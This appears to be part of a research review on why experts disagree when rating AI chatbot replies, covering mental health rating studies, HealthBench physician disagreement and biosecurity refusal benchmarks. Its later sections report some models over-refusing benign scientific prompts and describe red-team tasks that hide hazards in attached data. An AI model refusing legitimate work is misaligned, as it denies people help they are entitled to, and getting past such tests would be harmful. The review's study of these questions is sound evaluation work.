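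Even there, the rubric may have caused part of the split. It assigns a 2 to a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 to a reply that clearly states its role and recommends professional care when warranted. Many replies probably fell between these descriptions because they had no disclaimer but made a sensible referral and didn't overstep. Rater A could reasonably choose 4 because of the referral, and rater C could reasonably choose 2 because of the missing disclaimer. C's reading is arguably more literal, since a 4 requires a role statement. An added line on how to score such replies might have brought the scores much closer together, but the psychiatrists could have followed it and still disagreed about what chatbots should do.

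A more basic problem is that only one rater held each outlook. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of Rater C's cultural orientation from the effects of Rater C's different degree, different training in therapy and perhaps stricter temperament. To show that outlooks drive ratings, researchers would need several psychiatrists with each outlook, and would have to find that those who share an outlook agree more with each other than with the rest.

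Nobody rated the same reply twice, so the study cannot separate random error from a rater's stable reactions to particular replies. If a rater gives a reply a 3 in March and a 5 in April, the difference is random error, but if that rater gives it a 3 both times and another rater gives it a 5, they may differ in outlook. Jafari and colleagues estimate that about 27% of the variance in the pooled scores reflects true differences between replies. They attribute the other 73% to rater disagreement and measurement error, but cannot tell how much of it comes from differences in principle and how much is random.

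Attitudes to AI are another possible cause. The researchers acknowledge that the psychiatrists' prior views on whether and how to use AI for mental health support influenced their frameworks. Such views vary widely among psychiatrists. In the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice* (2026), 40% expected AI-assisted treatment to be riskier than traditional approaches, while 38% expected it to make mental health professionals more effective. C's rule about disclaimers is at least partly an opinion about AI. The rule may be a good one, but a developer who records it as a clinical judgment treats it as if it rested only on C's psychiatric training.

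Jafari and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They note that three raters cannot represent the range of outlooks in psychiatry, that all three trained in the United States, and that the raters judged single replies rather than whole conversations. They tried only one calibration session and concede that further calibration might reduce the remaining differences, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that better calibration could not resolve the disagreement. Bentley's validation study of VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, is one source on how well clinicians agree under a different procedure.

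Other researchers can check parts of the argument without recruiting anyone, because SISL's public repository, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, contains the study's prompts, replies, ratings and code. They could search the replies for statements such as "I'm an AI" and see whether C scored those replies higher on boundaries, as C's account would lead us to expect. They could also calculate the consistency version of the ICC to see how similarly the three psychiatrists ranked the replies.

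### The poll of more than 100 psychiatrists

The researchers later polled a larger group, over 100 psychiatrists in the audience, when they presented their findings at the American Psychiatric Association's 2026 annual meeting in San Francisco in May (Psychiatric News, 2026). *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), an article from Stanford HAI, the university institute that partly funded the study, reports that responses were "almost evenly split across the board" on safety, empathy and correctness.

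The article omits the counts, the replies that the audience judged, and how the researchers asked the questions. An even split could mean that half the audience chose each of two answers or, far more strikingly, that the scores spread over all five levels. The researchers may also have picked replies that had already divided their three raters, in which case the poll would confirm that those replies are contested but not show how common such replies are. Still, the poll makes it harder to blame the whole problem on one unusual psychiatrist.

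Jafari told Stanford HAI that averaging the scores of experts who disagree does not produce ground truth, whether there are 3, 10 or 1,000 of them. Adding experts would make the average much more stable. If the single-rater ICC of 0.087 for boundaries held in a larger group, the average of 100 psychiatrists' scores would have a reliability of about 0.90. But Jafari's objection is about what that average would mean. If half the profession wants an explicit disclaimer in every reply and half considers a referral sufficient, the average will fall between the two positions, and a chatbot trained toward it may satisfy neither group.

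Stanford HAI also describes the safety-first, engagement-centered and culturally informed outlooks as "the three clinical frameworks in use today". The study cannot support that description, because it is based on interviews with three psychiatrists, each assigned one framework. A fourth psychiatrist might have shared one of these outlooks, combined two of them or held a different one.

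## Whether clearer rubrics, training or more context remove disagreement

Six clinicians who rated how chatbots handle suicide risk agreed far more than the three psychiatrists did. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, report an alpha of 0.77 for the clinicians (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82). Jafari and colleagues' alpha for the psychiatrists was 0.15 when all eight factors were pooled. Raters in both studies were experienced, worked alone and judged replies to people in distress. If the gap comes from how each team set up the task, much of the psychiatrists' disagreement was avoidable.

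### A form of 30 behaviors in place of quality scales

The six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that built VERA-MH. In this benchmark, one language model plays a user, the chatbot being tested replies, and another model scores the conversation with a rubric. Bentley's team needed to know whether people could apply the rubric consistently, because without consistent human ratings the team would have had no standard for checking the automated scores.

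They generated 90 conversations between ten invented users and three chatbots, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The users' suicide risk ranged from none to immediate, and some disclosed it more openly than others. The raters were two psychologists, two professional counselors and two marriage and family therapists, with between 8 and 21 years of experience. One psychologist and two of the others rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had written the replies.

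The rubric covers five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and respects the limits of its role as an AI. The clinicians filled in a 30-item form, with each item tied to a specific criterion. Their answers rated the chatbot on each dimension as "best practice", "suboptimal" (for lapses unlikely to hurt anyone directly), "high potential for harm", or "not relevant" (if the user showed no sign of risk). The most severe item determined the rating, so a chatbot that encourages professional care and suggests coping strategies, but gives no crisis line when the user needs one, gets "high potential for harm" for guidance to human care.

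| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three psychiatrists with different specialties | Six psychologists, counselors and therapists from one company |
| Material | 360 single replies | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Task | Score each quality from 1 to 5 | Check for specific behaviors |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training and calibration, then feedback after each set of 30 conversations |
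| Pooled alpha | 0.15 | 0.77 |

Differences other than the form could also explain the gap, including the material being rated. The clinicians put 31% of their ratings in "best practice", 34% in "suboptimal", 24% in "high potential for harm" and 12% in "not relevant". With this spread, two ratings drawn at random would differ about 72% of the time. Two clinicians rating the same dimension of the same conversation differed 17% of the time, which gives the reported alpha (1 − 0.17/0.72). The psychiatrists saw mostly acceptable replies, and a range that narrow lowers alpha even when raters disagree no more often.

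Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the shared employer's procedures, culture and risk-management guidelines could also have raised agreement, and that the result might not hold without intensive training. The researchers all work for that company and hold equity in it. The confidence interval is probably also too narrow, because they calculated it as if the 90 conversations were independent, although each of the ten invented users appears in nine of them.

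*IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of clinical nutrition questions in Indonesian, offers a comparison without most of these differences. Three experts scored the same 50 answers from 1 to 5 for factuality, completeness and clinical safety. Kappa was 0.78 for factuality and 0.75 for completeness, but only 0.16 for safety. The experts differed widely in how strictly they judged safety, with average scores of 3.88, 4.66 and 2.94. The same people with the same training can agree on one criterion and not on another. They also had a reference answer, which helps more with judging whether an answer is correct or complete than whether it is safe enough.

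Language models acting as judges show the same pattern. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), three model judges reached an alpha of about 0.70 on whether a reply expressed a dosage, which they could check by looking for explicit wording. Alpha was 0.31 and 0.19 on the two categories that required clinical judgment.

### How agreement rose after the VERA-MH pilot

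VERA-MH's history is the best evidence that low agreement can improve. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 15 licensed clinicians rated 75 conversations, with at least three clinicians rating each one. Two clinicians who rated the same conversation gave different ratings 57% of the time, compared with 17% in the later study. The pilot clinicians agreed least, 36% of the time, on whether the chatbot had taken appropriate action in response to risk.

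Much of that agreement could have been due to chance. The pilot clinicians put 46% of their ratings in "best practice" and 7% in "actively damaging". Random ratings in those proportions would match at least 33% of the time, however the rest were split between the other categories. The clinicians' ratings matched 43% of the time, so their chance-corrected agreement was at most about 0.15, roughly the same as the psychiatrists'.

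The pilot team blamed the disagreement on limited training and response options that were hard to tell apart. They decided to revise the rubric, drop one of its five response options and plan proper training and calibration. If they had interviewed the clinicians about their reasons, they might well have heard several coherent clinical philosophies. A later version of the rubric is a sequence of up to 35 mostly yes-or-no questions, in which each answer determines the next question. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this structure made clinicians more consistent with one another.

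The rubric, training, raters and conversations all changed between the pilot and the validation, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. To separate the effects of the rubric and the training, a team would have to train one group of raters on the old rubric and another on the new one, and give a third group the new rubric without training.

### The splits that remained

The validation produced 450 sets of three ratings, one set for each dimension of each conversation. All three clinicians agreed on 336 of them and split two to one on 113. In the last set, each clinician chose a different category. So about a quarter of the benchmark's reference labels had at least one dissenter.

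The most common disagreement was between the two extremes. In 63 of the 229 mismatched pairs (27.5%), one clinician chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". Bentley and colleagues take this as a sign that some definitions need more work. They also admit that, under their scoring rule, two clinicians who agree on everything else about a chatbot's response can end up with opposite ratings if only one of them checks a severe item.

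Some of the items also require a clinical judgment. A chatbot has to give crisis resources "when indicated" and escalate if the risk is immediate, so the clinician must first decide how much danger the user is in. The clinicians' estimates of suicide risk matched the level the developers had written into the invented user in 72% of ratings, and most of the other estimates were lower. Disagreement was highest, at 34%, on guidance to human care, where the right response depends heavily on that estimate.

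Each panel had one psychologist and two counselors or therapists. If the counselors and therapists had shared an outlook that the psychologists lacked, they would often have outvoted the psychologist. They did so in only 7 of the 113 two-to-one splits, while about 38 would be expected if each panel member were equally likely to dissent. In the other 106, a counselor or therapist disagreed with the other two panelists. The disagreements look more like individual slips or individual readings than a clash between professions, although the psychologists may have known the rubric better. Because no two of the psychologists rated the same conversation, the splits are little evidence about differences in outlook among psychologists.

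### Agreement on how to apply a rule

The psychiatrists had disagreed most over whether a chatbot must tell users that it is an AI. VERA-MH's developers settled that question in the rubric, which includes reminding the user of the AI's limitations in "best practice" and rates a chatbot that fails to disclose or mention its AI status as "suboptimal". The clinicians only had to check whether the reminder was there, so Psychiatrists A and C could have rated that item the same way while still disagreeing about whether the reminder matters.

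The developers also decided how serious the omission is. Psychiatrist C gave replies without a reminder a 2 out of 5, while VERA-MH places them in the category with low potential for harm. VERA-MH rates asking unnecessary safety questions as "suboptimal" and failing to ask when there are signs of risk as having "high potential for harm". That ranking is defensible, since a user whose suicide risk goes unnoticed may die. But a clinician like psychiatrist B, who worried that users would abandon a cold or generic chatbot, might want a heavier penalty for unnecessary questions and could still apply the rubric as written.

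Bentley and colleagues say that no universal guidelines yet exist for what a chatbot must do about suicide risk. To write these rules, the developers drew on research, advisories from clinical and advocacy organizations, and suicide prevention frameworks, then collected comments from outside clinicians, AI developers and people with lived experience. In their 2026 paper, Belli and colleagues describe choosing what to measure as fundamentally an issue of power. They expect the rubric to change as views of best practice change, and acknowledge that their invented users mainly reflect an American population and its values.

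An alpha of 0.77 is therefore good evidence that trained clinicians can apply these rules consistently, but not that other clinicians would have written the same ones. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote their own rubrics for the same cases, and the researchers compared how the rubrics ranked the same AI outputs using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median between two clinicians' rubrics ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 across seven experiments. Leaving ties aside, this means that two rubrics put between 69% and 79% of pairs of outputs in the same order. A developer who trains everyone to use one clinician's rubric would get high agreement, but might have ranked the systems differently with another clinician's.

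Developers can check some rules against outside evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper that criticizes medical AI for neglecting treatment outcomes, compares the 1,135 criteria of the HealthBench Professional benchmark with clinical guidelines. Of the 985 criteria that concerned medicine, 881 had direct support in a guideline and 28 contradicted one. Another 67 had no counterpart in the guideline cited, and for the other 9 the guideline noted a lack of evidence or consensus. Two physicians could always agree on whether a reply meets one of the 28 contradictory criteria and still reward bad advice. This kind of check works for drug doses, but without an accepted guideline it can't settle whether a chatbot should keep reminding a user that it is a machine.

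Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clarifying a rubric so that raters agree more also brings their ratings closer to expert opinion. Their raters were five language models, so the result may not carry over to clinicians. They split each rubric into smaller criteria and had one of the models rewrite those on which the five disagreed most. As a control, they rewrote an equal number of the other criteria. On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised alpha, a measure of agreement among the models, by 0.069 over the original rubric, and the control edits produced little of that gain. Agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations from HealthBench, the rewriting improved neither kind of agreement.

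### Calibration and conformity

Jafari and colleagues give a similar reason for not training their psychiatrists longer. They argue that prolonged discussion can lead experts to adopt a common stance, so their ratings measure conformity instead of independent professional judgment. They say that settling the disagreement over the AI reminder would require one psychiatrist to abandon a clinical philosophy. They make the same objection to adjudication, which assumes that there is a correct answer for discussion to uncover.

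One argument for training raters to apply a single standard is that professions routinely rely on shared standards. A hospital doesn't let each nurse choose their own threshold for calling a doctor. Psychiatrists created the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* partly because clinicians often disagreed when diagnosing the same patients. Clinicians can follow a protocol while believing it should be different, and patients benefit from knowing what to expect. By that reasoning, such training is no more suspect than teaching raters to use a blood pressure cuff.

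The reply works if the developer presents the result as a measure of compliance with a particular standard and says who wrote that standard. The raters' agreement doesn't prove that the profession endorses it. If three psychiatrists learn to mark down every response without an AI reminder, for example, their agreement provides no new evidence that the reminder helps anyone.

To test how calibration affects ratings, a developer could train two groups separately, with different leaders and the same written rubric. If training clarifies the rubric, raters should agree across groups almost as well as within them. If it mainly transmits the leader's opinions, each group should agree internally but differ from the other. The published VERA-MH validation had only one group of clinicians, so it can't make this comparison. It does offer some evidence that the clinicians didn't gradually converge.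 They received general feedback after each batch of 30 conversations, yet alpha was 0.81 after the first batch and 0.77 by the end, so any conformity must have arisen before the rating began.

### How physicians disagree in HealthBench

The studies so far involve a handful of raters, while HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, has many more ratings. To check its automated grading, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases. Each case consists of a conversation, a chatbot's reply and one written criterion, which the physician marks as met or not met. This is similar to VERA-MH's form, but the physicians came from many specialties and the criteria cover medicine in general.

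*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Japanese physicians disagreed about as often on a localized version. Two of them agreed on 75.6% of 911 items in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), with a kappa of 0.51.

To find where the variation lies, Borgohain and Mariathas coded each judgment as 1 for met and 0 for not met, and fitted a model of the form

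label = overall average + physician + criterion + residual

The physician term reflects how readily a given physician marks criteria as met in general. The criterion term reflects how often replies meet a given criterion, and the residual contains everything else.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

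Physicians' general strictness explains little of the disagreement here, in contrast to the psychiatrists' boundary scores. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion share can reflect differences in how often replies meet each criterion, even if physicians always agree. In a model of disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance. Physicians did disagree more about criteria with more evaluative wording, but wording and length together explained about 1%.

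The residual also includes differences between cases, although Borgohain and Mariathas treat it as a measure of disagreement alone. Their model has no term for the case, so if one reply clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, that difference goes into the residual even when every physician agrees about both replies. The published figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians who judge the same case differ about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no labels the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement about the same case makes up about 61% of it. The remaining 39% reflects differences between cases, and more than half of that is in the residual.

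The same figures imply a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.38, which is closer to the psychiatrists' 0.15 than to the VERA-MH clinicians' 0.77. Yes-or-no criteria alone are therefore not enough for high agreement. The physicians did not share an employer, and many of the criteria required them to make a judgment. An automated classification labeled about 70% of the criteria as normative, meaning that they state how a reply should be.

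Physicians may differ in outlook even though the physician term is small, because one who is strict about emergency referrals and relaxed about expressions of uncertainty may look average overall. When the researchers added a term for each physician's standard on each criterion, the criterion component fell by half. This suggests that these criterion-specific standards account for roughly 8% of the label variance, about three times as much as general strictness. They are the closest match in the HealthBench data to the pattern Jafari and colleagues describe, but they don't explain most of the disagreement.

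### Missing information and medical uncertainty

Part of HealthBench has labels, agreed on by physicians in a separate process, that show whether a user's message left out important information or was ambiguously phrased, or whether the medicine itself was uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas call uncertainty from the user's message reducible, because more details from the user could remove it, and uncertainty in the medicine irreducible.

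| Type of message | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when information was missing or ambiguous as when there was no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.01). This is surprising, since doctors might be expected to disagree most where the evidence is unclear. Perhaps they agree that a reply should admit the uncertainty, even if they would treat the patient differently.

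These categories explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. The researchers conclude that better-designed scenarios would help but leave most of the disagreement in place. That conclusion is fair, though the 3% figure could understate the benefit. It is low because the categories predict individual cases poorly. Physicians agreed on 72% of the cases with missing information and split on 13% of the others. If supplying the missing information brought the disagreement rate in the third row down to that of the first, about 500 of the roughly 1,640 splits in this subset, or 31%, would disappear.

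That estimate assumes that missing information causes the disagreement. But the physicians may also have judged those cases by different criteria from the other cases. When a message is incomplete, a natural criterion is whether the chatbot asked for the missing details, and doctors differ on when to ask and when to answer. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate in HealthBench, at 30.0%. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to add the missing facts to some messages and leave the replies and criteria unchanged.

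In 94.1% of cases exactly two physicians gave a judgment, so when they disagreed, the data don't show which view is more common. Because no physician judged the same case twice, the researchers also can't distinguish a physician's settled view of a case from a passing impression.

### Five causes and how to tell them apart

In 2015 Aroyo and Welty, who study how people label data, traced disagreement to ambiguous content, underspecified guidelines and differences between annotators. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise* divides the last of these into level noise, a consistent difference in strictness; pattern noise, a person's particular reaction to particular cases; and occasion noise, variation in the same person from one time to another. An evaluative framework, in the psychiatrist study's sense, would appear as pattern noise that follows a principle. "Noise" is a poor name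 for this, because a principled reaction may be worth keeping.

Put together, these accounts give five causes, each of which calls for a different test.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Add the missing facts to the item and have people rate it again | Scores move closer together |
| Vague criterion | Have comparable groups apply the old and the new wording | The group with the new wording agrees more |
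| Strictness | Have every rater judge every item | Averages differ, but the order of the items is similar |
| Outlook | Recruit several raters with each outlook, interview them first and have them all judge the same items | Raters who share an outlook agree more with one another than with the rest |
| Inconsistency within one person | Repeat some items weeks later without telling the rater | The rater's own scores change |

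In a crossed design, every rater judges every item. This is the only way to compare raters without also comparing the items they received. The psychiatrist study was crossed, so it could measure raters' strictness well. HealthBench was not crossed, since most cases had two of its 186 graders.

None of these studies had human raters judge the same item twice, though repeat ratings would be informative and easy to collect. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time. If physicians are nearly as inconsistent when they grade chatbots, a good deal of what looks like disagreement between experts is inconsistency within each expert. Interviews would probably miss this, since few raters will say that they might have scored an item differently on another day.

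Adding context doesn't always reduce disagreement. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested it with crowdworkers, who rated how toxic online comments were and how similar pairs of words were. They measured each rater's own uncertainty separately from disagreement between raters. For the tenth of items with the most uncertainty, context lowered uncertainty by 26% for comments and 21% for word pairs. For the tenth with the most disagreement, guidelines written after a group discussion reduced disagreement by 11% for comments and 22% for word pairs. But when the researchers added context to every item, disagreement rose by 3.5% for comments and 2.1% for word pairs. People can weigh the added facts differently. In the invented weight-loss case, learning that the user once had an eating disorder might bring the endocrinologist closer to the therapist's view, but learning that the user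 is a nurse could reassure only one of them.

Disagreements are also commonly divided into resolvable and irresolvable, depending on whether discussion can settle them. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) studied crowdworkers who classified texts and then exchanged arguments. Discussion improved accuracy. Whether a case could be resolved depended on how far apart the workers were at the start and why, but also on how much and how well they discussed it, so resolvability is partly a property of the discussion. People who still disagree after ten minutes of typed messages might agree after an hour in a room, but the cause of their disagreement is gone only if they agreed because someone found the relevant fact, rather than because someone got tired of arguing.

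### Why both results can be right

The two mental health studies conflict less than their agreement coefficients suggest. Bentley's team decided which behaviors mattered, then asked clinicians whether a chatbot had shown them. Jafari and colleagues asked psychiatrists how good a reply was and left them more room to decide what mattered. Experts who disagree about what matters can still agree on whether a chatbot did a particular thing, so high agreement in the first study is compatible with low agreement in the second. Training, a shared workplace and a wider range of chatbot behavior probably added to the gap.

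The rise in agreement after the VERA-MH pilot suggests that more calibration could have helped the psychiatrists, who had only one 90-minute session. A clearer form might also have fixed the ambiguous descriptions in their boundaries scale. But the psychiatrists' interviews show that professionals dispute at least one of VERA-MH's rules, which the benchmark's alpha does not measure.

Researchers could test how much each difference matters by swapping the two groups' tasks, and both teams have published the necessary material. Psychiatrists with different outlooks would fill in the 30-item form for the VERA-MH conversations, and Spring Health's clinicians would score the 360 single replies from 1 to 5. If the psychiatrists agreed on the form, the earlier disagreement came largely from the scales and the material. If the company's clinicians agreed even on the scales, their shared training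 or workplace would be the more likely explanation. Before rating anything, both groups could also say whether they endorse each of the 30 items and how severe they consider each failure. Their answers would show how far they agree about the rules themselves, which neither study has measured.

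## Disagreement among biosecurity experts about dangerous knowledge

Virologists can agree that everything in a chatbot's reply is correct and still disagree about whether the chatbot should have given it. Clinicians mostly judge a reply by whether it is good for the user. Biosecurity experts also have to consider what other people might do with the same information, because a reply that helps a student with a thesis could help someone else plan an attack. Their judgment depends on how likely misuse is, how much the reply adds to what anyone can already find, and how much useful research is worth giving up to prevent a rare disaster. They can partly check what a reply adds by searching the literature. But biological attacks are so rare that experts can learn little from past cases about how likely misuse is, and how much research to give up is a question of values.

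Governments faced this problem long before chatbots, when deciding which experiments to fund and oversee. US policy from 2024 defines dual-use research of concern (DURC) as life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or technology that someone could misuse, with little or no modification, to seriously threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. This definition leaves a lot open to interpretation. *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists* (Millett, Alexanian et al., 2023) discusses the phrase "reasonably anticipated" in related US guidance. The phrase could cover all research where a dangerous result would not surprise the researcher, or only the far smaller share where the researcher would be surprised if the result were safe.

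### How 18 experts reviewed four student projects

Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, measured how much reviewers disagreed about the same four past projects from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer organisms. A separate group of experts had helped pick projects that raised enough concern to deserve a review. One team wanted insects to spread a virus that protects crops from bacteria, and another wanted to make a fungus better at killing cockroaches. A third worked on proteins with building blocks not found in nature, and the fourth worked on bacteria that produce psilocybin, a psychedelic drug under study as a psychiatric treatment.

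The reviewers were 18 people with experience of assessing such risks and 49 recent iGEM students. Each reviewer could assess up to four projects, and each project got 8 to 11 expert reviews. Reviewers read a packet of four to eight pages, then answered questions about the nature, size and likelihood of possible harms and benefits. The questions were adapted from a US government guide. Reviewers also rated the project's overall DURC risk from 1 to 5 and considered eight precautions, which ranged from extra training to stopping the project.

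The experts' risk ratings for two of the projects covered four of the five levels. Their ratings varied as much as the students' did. Their estimates of the share of current synthetic biology research with DURC potential ranged from 3% to 100%.

The experts also disagreed about what to do. On average, two experts who had assessed the same project agreed on whether to recommend about 60% of the eight precautions. Two people picking precautions at random, at the experts' average rate of 2.43 per project, would agree on about 58%, so the chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.05. Agreement on whether to change or stop a project was higher, at 81%, but mainly because few experts wanted to do either.

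Two of the eight experts who reviewed the crop project would have stopped it, and one of eight would have stopped the psilocybin project. US policy requires research institutions to use review panels of at least five people. Greene and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen panel of five would have a 24% chance of including nobody who wanted to stop the crop project, and a 51% chance for the psilocybin project. A panel without objectors would probably become more confident as its members talked. These percentages are rough because they rest on the opinions of three reviewers, but the argument applies equally to a small panel that labels items for a benchmark.

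Experts in real reviews probably disagree less than the study suggests. The experts in the study worked alone, could not question the teams, and saw only borderline cases. Three of the four projects had average risk ratings too close to tell apart, so the experts had few real differences to agree on. However, Greene and colleagues merged four levels of recommendation into "yes" and "no", which may have hidden some disagreement.

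Some of the disagreement may come from unclear terms. Students rated the psilocybin project 3.50 for risk and experts rated it 1.80, perhaps because the two groups had different ideas about whether making an illegal drug counts as dual use. A line in the instructions could settle whether it does. Reviewers may also lack facts, so Greene and colleagues suggest giving them data on how often such projects succeed, what precautions cost, and how many people have the skills and the will to misuse the results. Greene and colleagues also want forms to ask for a specific harm and how it would come about, and panel members to write down their views before discussion starts.

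Better information would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Greene and colleagues look to the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which assumes a risk tolerance low enough that nearly everyone would accept it and requires safety measures to meet it. They admit that the risk of a reactor accident is much easier to model than the actions of a future attacker. Finally, they suggest making precautions cheaper, since people who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on an inexpensive safeguard.

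### BioTIER admits only prompts that win consensus

Benchmarks in this field usually measure refusals, which people can recognize fairly reliably. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two annotators agreed on whether the model had refused in 90.5% of 200 replies (kappa 0.81). Deciding whether the model should have refused is harder, and four recent benchmarks handle it in different ways.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) includes only prompts that won consensus in three rounds of expert review. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts. Of these, 249 cover the most dangerous topics, and models should refuse them for practically everyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research, and models should answer them only for verified scientists. The remaining 144 are benign, though some are general questions about risky fields that test whether a model refuses too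 much.

The benchmark excludes any prompt that reviewers still disagree about. The middle set may have made consensus easier, because experts who disagree about banning an answer can agree to restrict it. But the main refusal score combines the two restricted sets and assumes an ordinary user. A model that refused all 249 of the most dangerous prompts and answered the 149 on dual-use research would score 63%, even though a developer who thinks the public should have those answers would consider that result perfect.

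The score therefore measures how closely a model follows this panel's access policy. It does not measure how much a reply would help an attacker, because any substantive answer counts as a failure to refuse, even an inaccurate one. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the experts' risk thresholds are subjective. That subjectivity matters most for prompts near the boundary between benign and restricted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the restricted prompts, the highest rate among 52 models, but answered only 76.3% of the benign ones. Its unwanted refusals clustered in benign questions about risky fields, and a stricter panel might have counted some as correct.

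Developers and the panel may also disagree about the most dangerous prompts. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in one theme from the most dangerous set. Marshall and colleagues call this a blind spot in the models' safeguards. Some developers may instead have considered the theme less dangerous. Outsiders cannot judge this explanation because the paper withholds the theme's name for safety.

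### SciHazard takes severity from the law

*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong et al., 2026) covers 12 disciplines, from biology to economics, and relies on existing law for much of the judgment. Each question gets a severity level from 1 to 5, based on a table that combines how strictly official rules control the material with the question's intent, which ranges from defense to explicit weaponization. Three language models apply the table and vote, and human experts settle ties. Ambiguous cases go to the higher tier, so even contested questions get a definite label.

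The models and experts used the same table to label a sample of 360 questions. Their labels matched 91% of the time and never differed by more than one level. Li, Xiong and colleagues conclude that labeling severity means applying rules, with little room for subjective judgment. As with the VERA-MH form, this agreement does not show that the rules are right.

If a model does not refuse, its harm score is

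S = H × (E + N) / 8

H is the severity level of the question. E and N are ratings from 1 to 4. E measures whether someone could carry out what the reply describes, and N measures how much the reply adds to public knowledge. The law strongly affects the harm score. A question about unregulated material has a severity of at most 3, even if it states a malicious purpose, while the same question about strictly controlled material has a severity of 5. If regulators added the material to a control list, the harm score for an unchanged reply could rise by two thirds.

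SciHazard also has evidence on why experts disagree. Three doctoral candidates in the relevant field rated each of 173 replies. Alpha was 0.57 for a single rating of overall harm, but 0.81 for E and 0.77 for N. Li, Xiong and colleagues infer that the raters agreed about the parts but weighed them differently. This fits the idea that experts can agree on what a reply adds to public knowledge and still differ on how dangerous it is. But the levels for E and N had detailed descriptions, while those for overall harm had labels such as "minor" and "moderate", so vague wording could explain part of the gap.

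The developers chose to weight E and N equally in the formula. Alpha for the combined score was 0.83, but some of that agreement comes from the formula itself, which multiplies all three raters' scores for a reply by the same severity level.

### RefusalBench sorts requests by public databases

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) also uses fixed rules. It has 47 groups of three prompts about computational protein design, and only the target protein changes within each group. The benign version uses an ordinary human protein. The borderline version uses a protein from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory or is on a World Health Organization priority list. The dual-use version uses a protein from an organism under the strictest controls, or one that a public protein database labels as a toxin.

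The main measure, Youden's J, is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Borderline prompts, the contested third of the benchmark, are published and tested but do not count toward J, so they do not affect the main ranking. Weidener and colleagues say that independent experts would have to judge whether refusing a borderline prompt was warranted.

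The dual-use prompts are also contestable, because they have a legitimate research purpose. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote 15 more prompts with an explicitly harmful aim and no medical or defensive purpose, which any well-designed model should refuse. The table shows how J changes for five of the 19 models when these prompts replace the dual-use ones.

| Model | Refused benign prompts | Refused dual-use prompts | Refused explicitly harmful prompts | J, dual-use | J, explicitly harmful |
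|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 6.8% | 89.3% | 0.06 | 0.89 |

Gemini rises from eighth place to second when models are ranked only on the explicitly harmful prompts. It looks like one of the best-calibrated models on those prompts but seems to barely detect risk in the dual-use ones. A reader who thinks scientists should get help with regulated proteins would prefer the ranking that puts Gemini second.

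### BioSecBench-Refusal leaves the threshold to the developer

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) argue in *BioSecBench-Refusal* that no single refusal profile is correct, because acceptable risk depends on values, laws and the users a system serves, so a public chatbot and a platform for verified scientists should behave differently. Their benchmark has 46 "Red-Team" tasks, which hide a serious hazard in attached data, and 61 "Routine" tasks adapted from published research. They say the Routine tasks are not "perfectly safe". Contested tasks can therefore stay in the benchmark, and the refusal rate on Routine tasks measures how strict a system is without setting a standard for how strict it should be.

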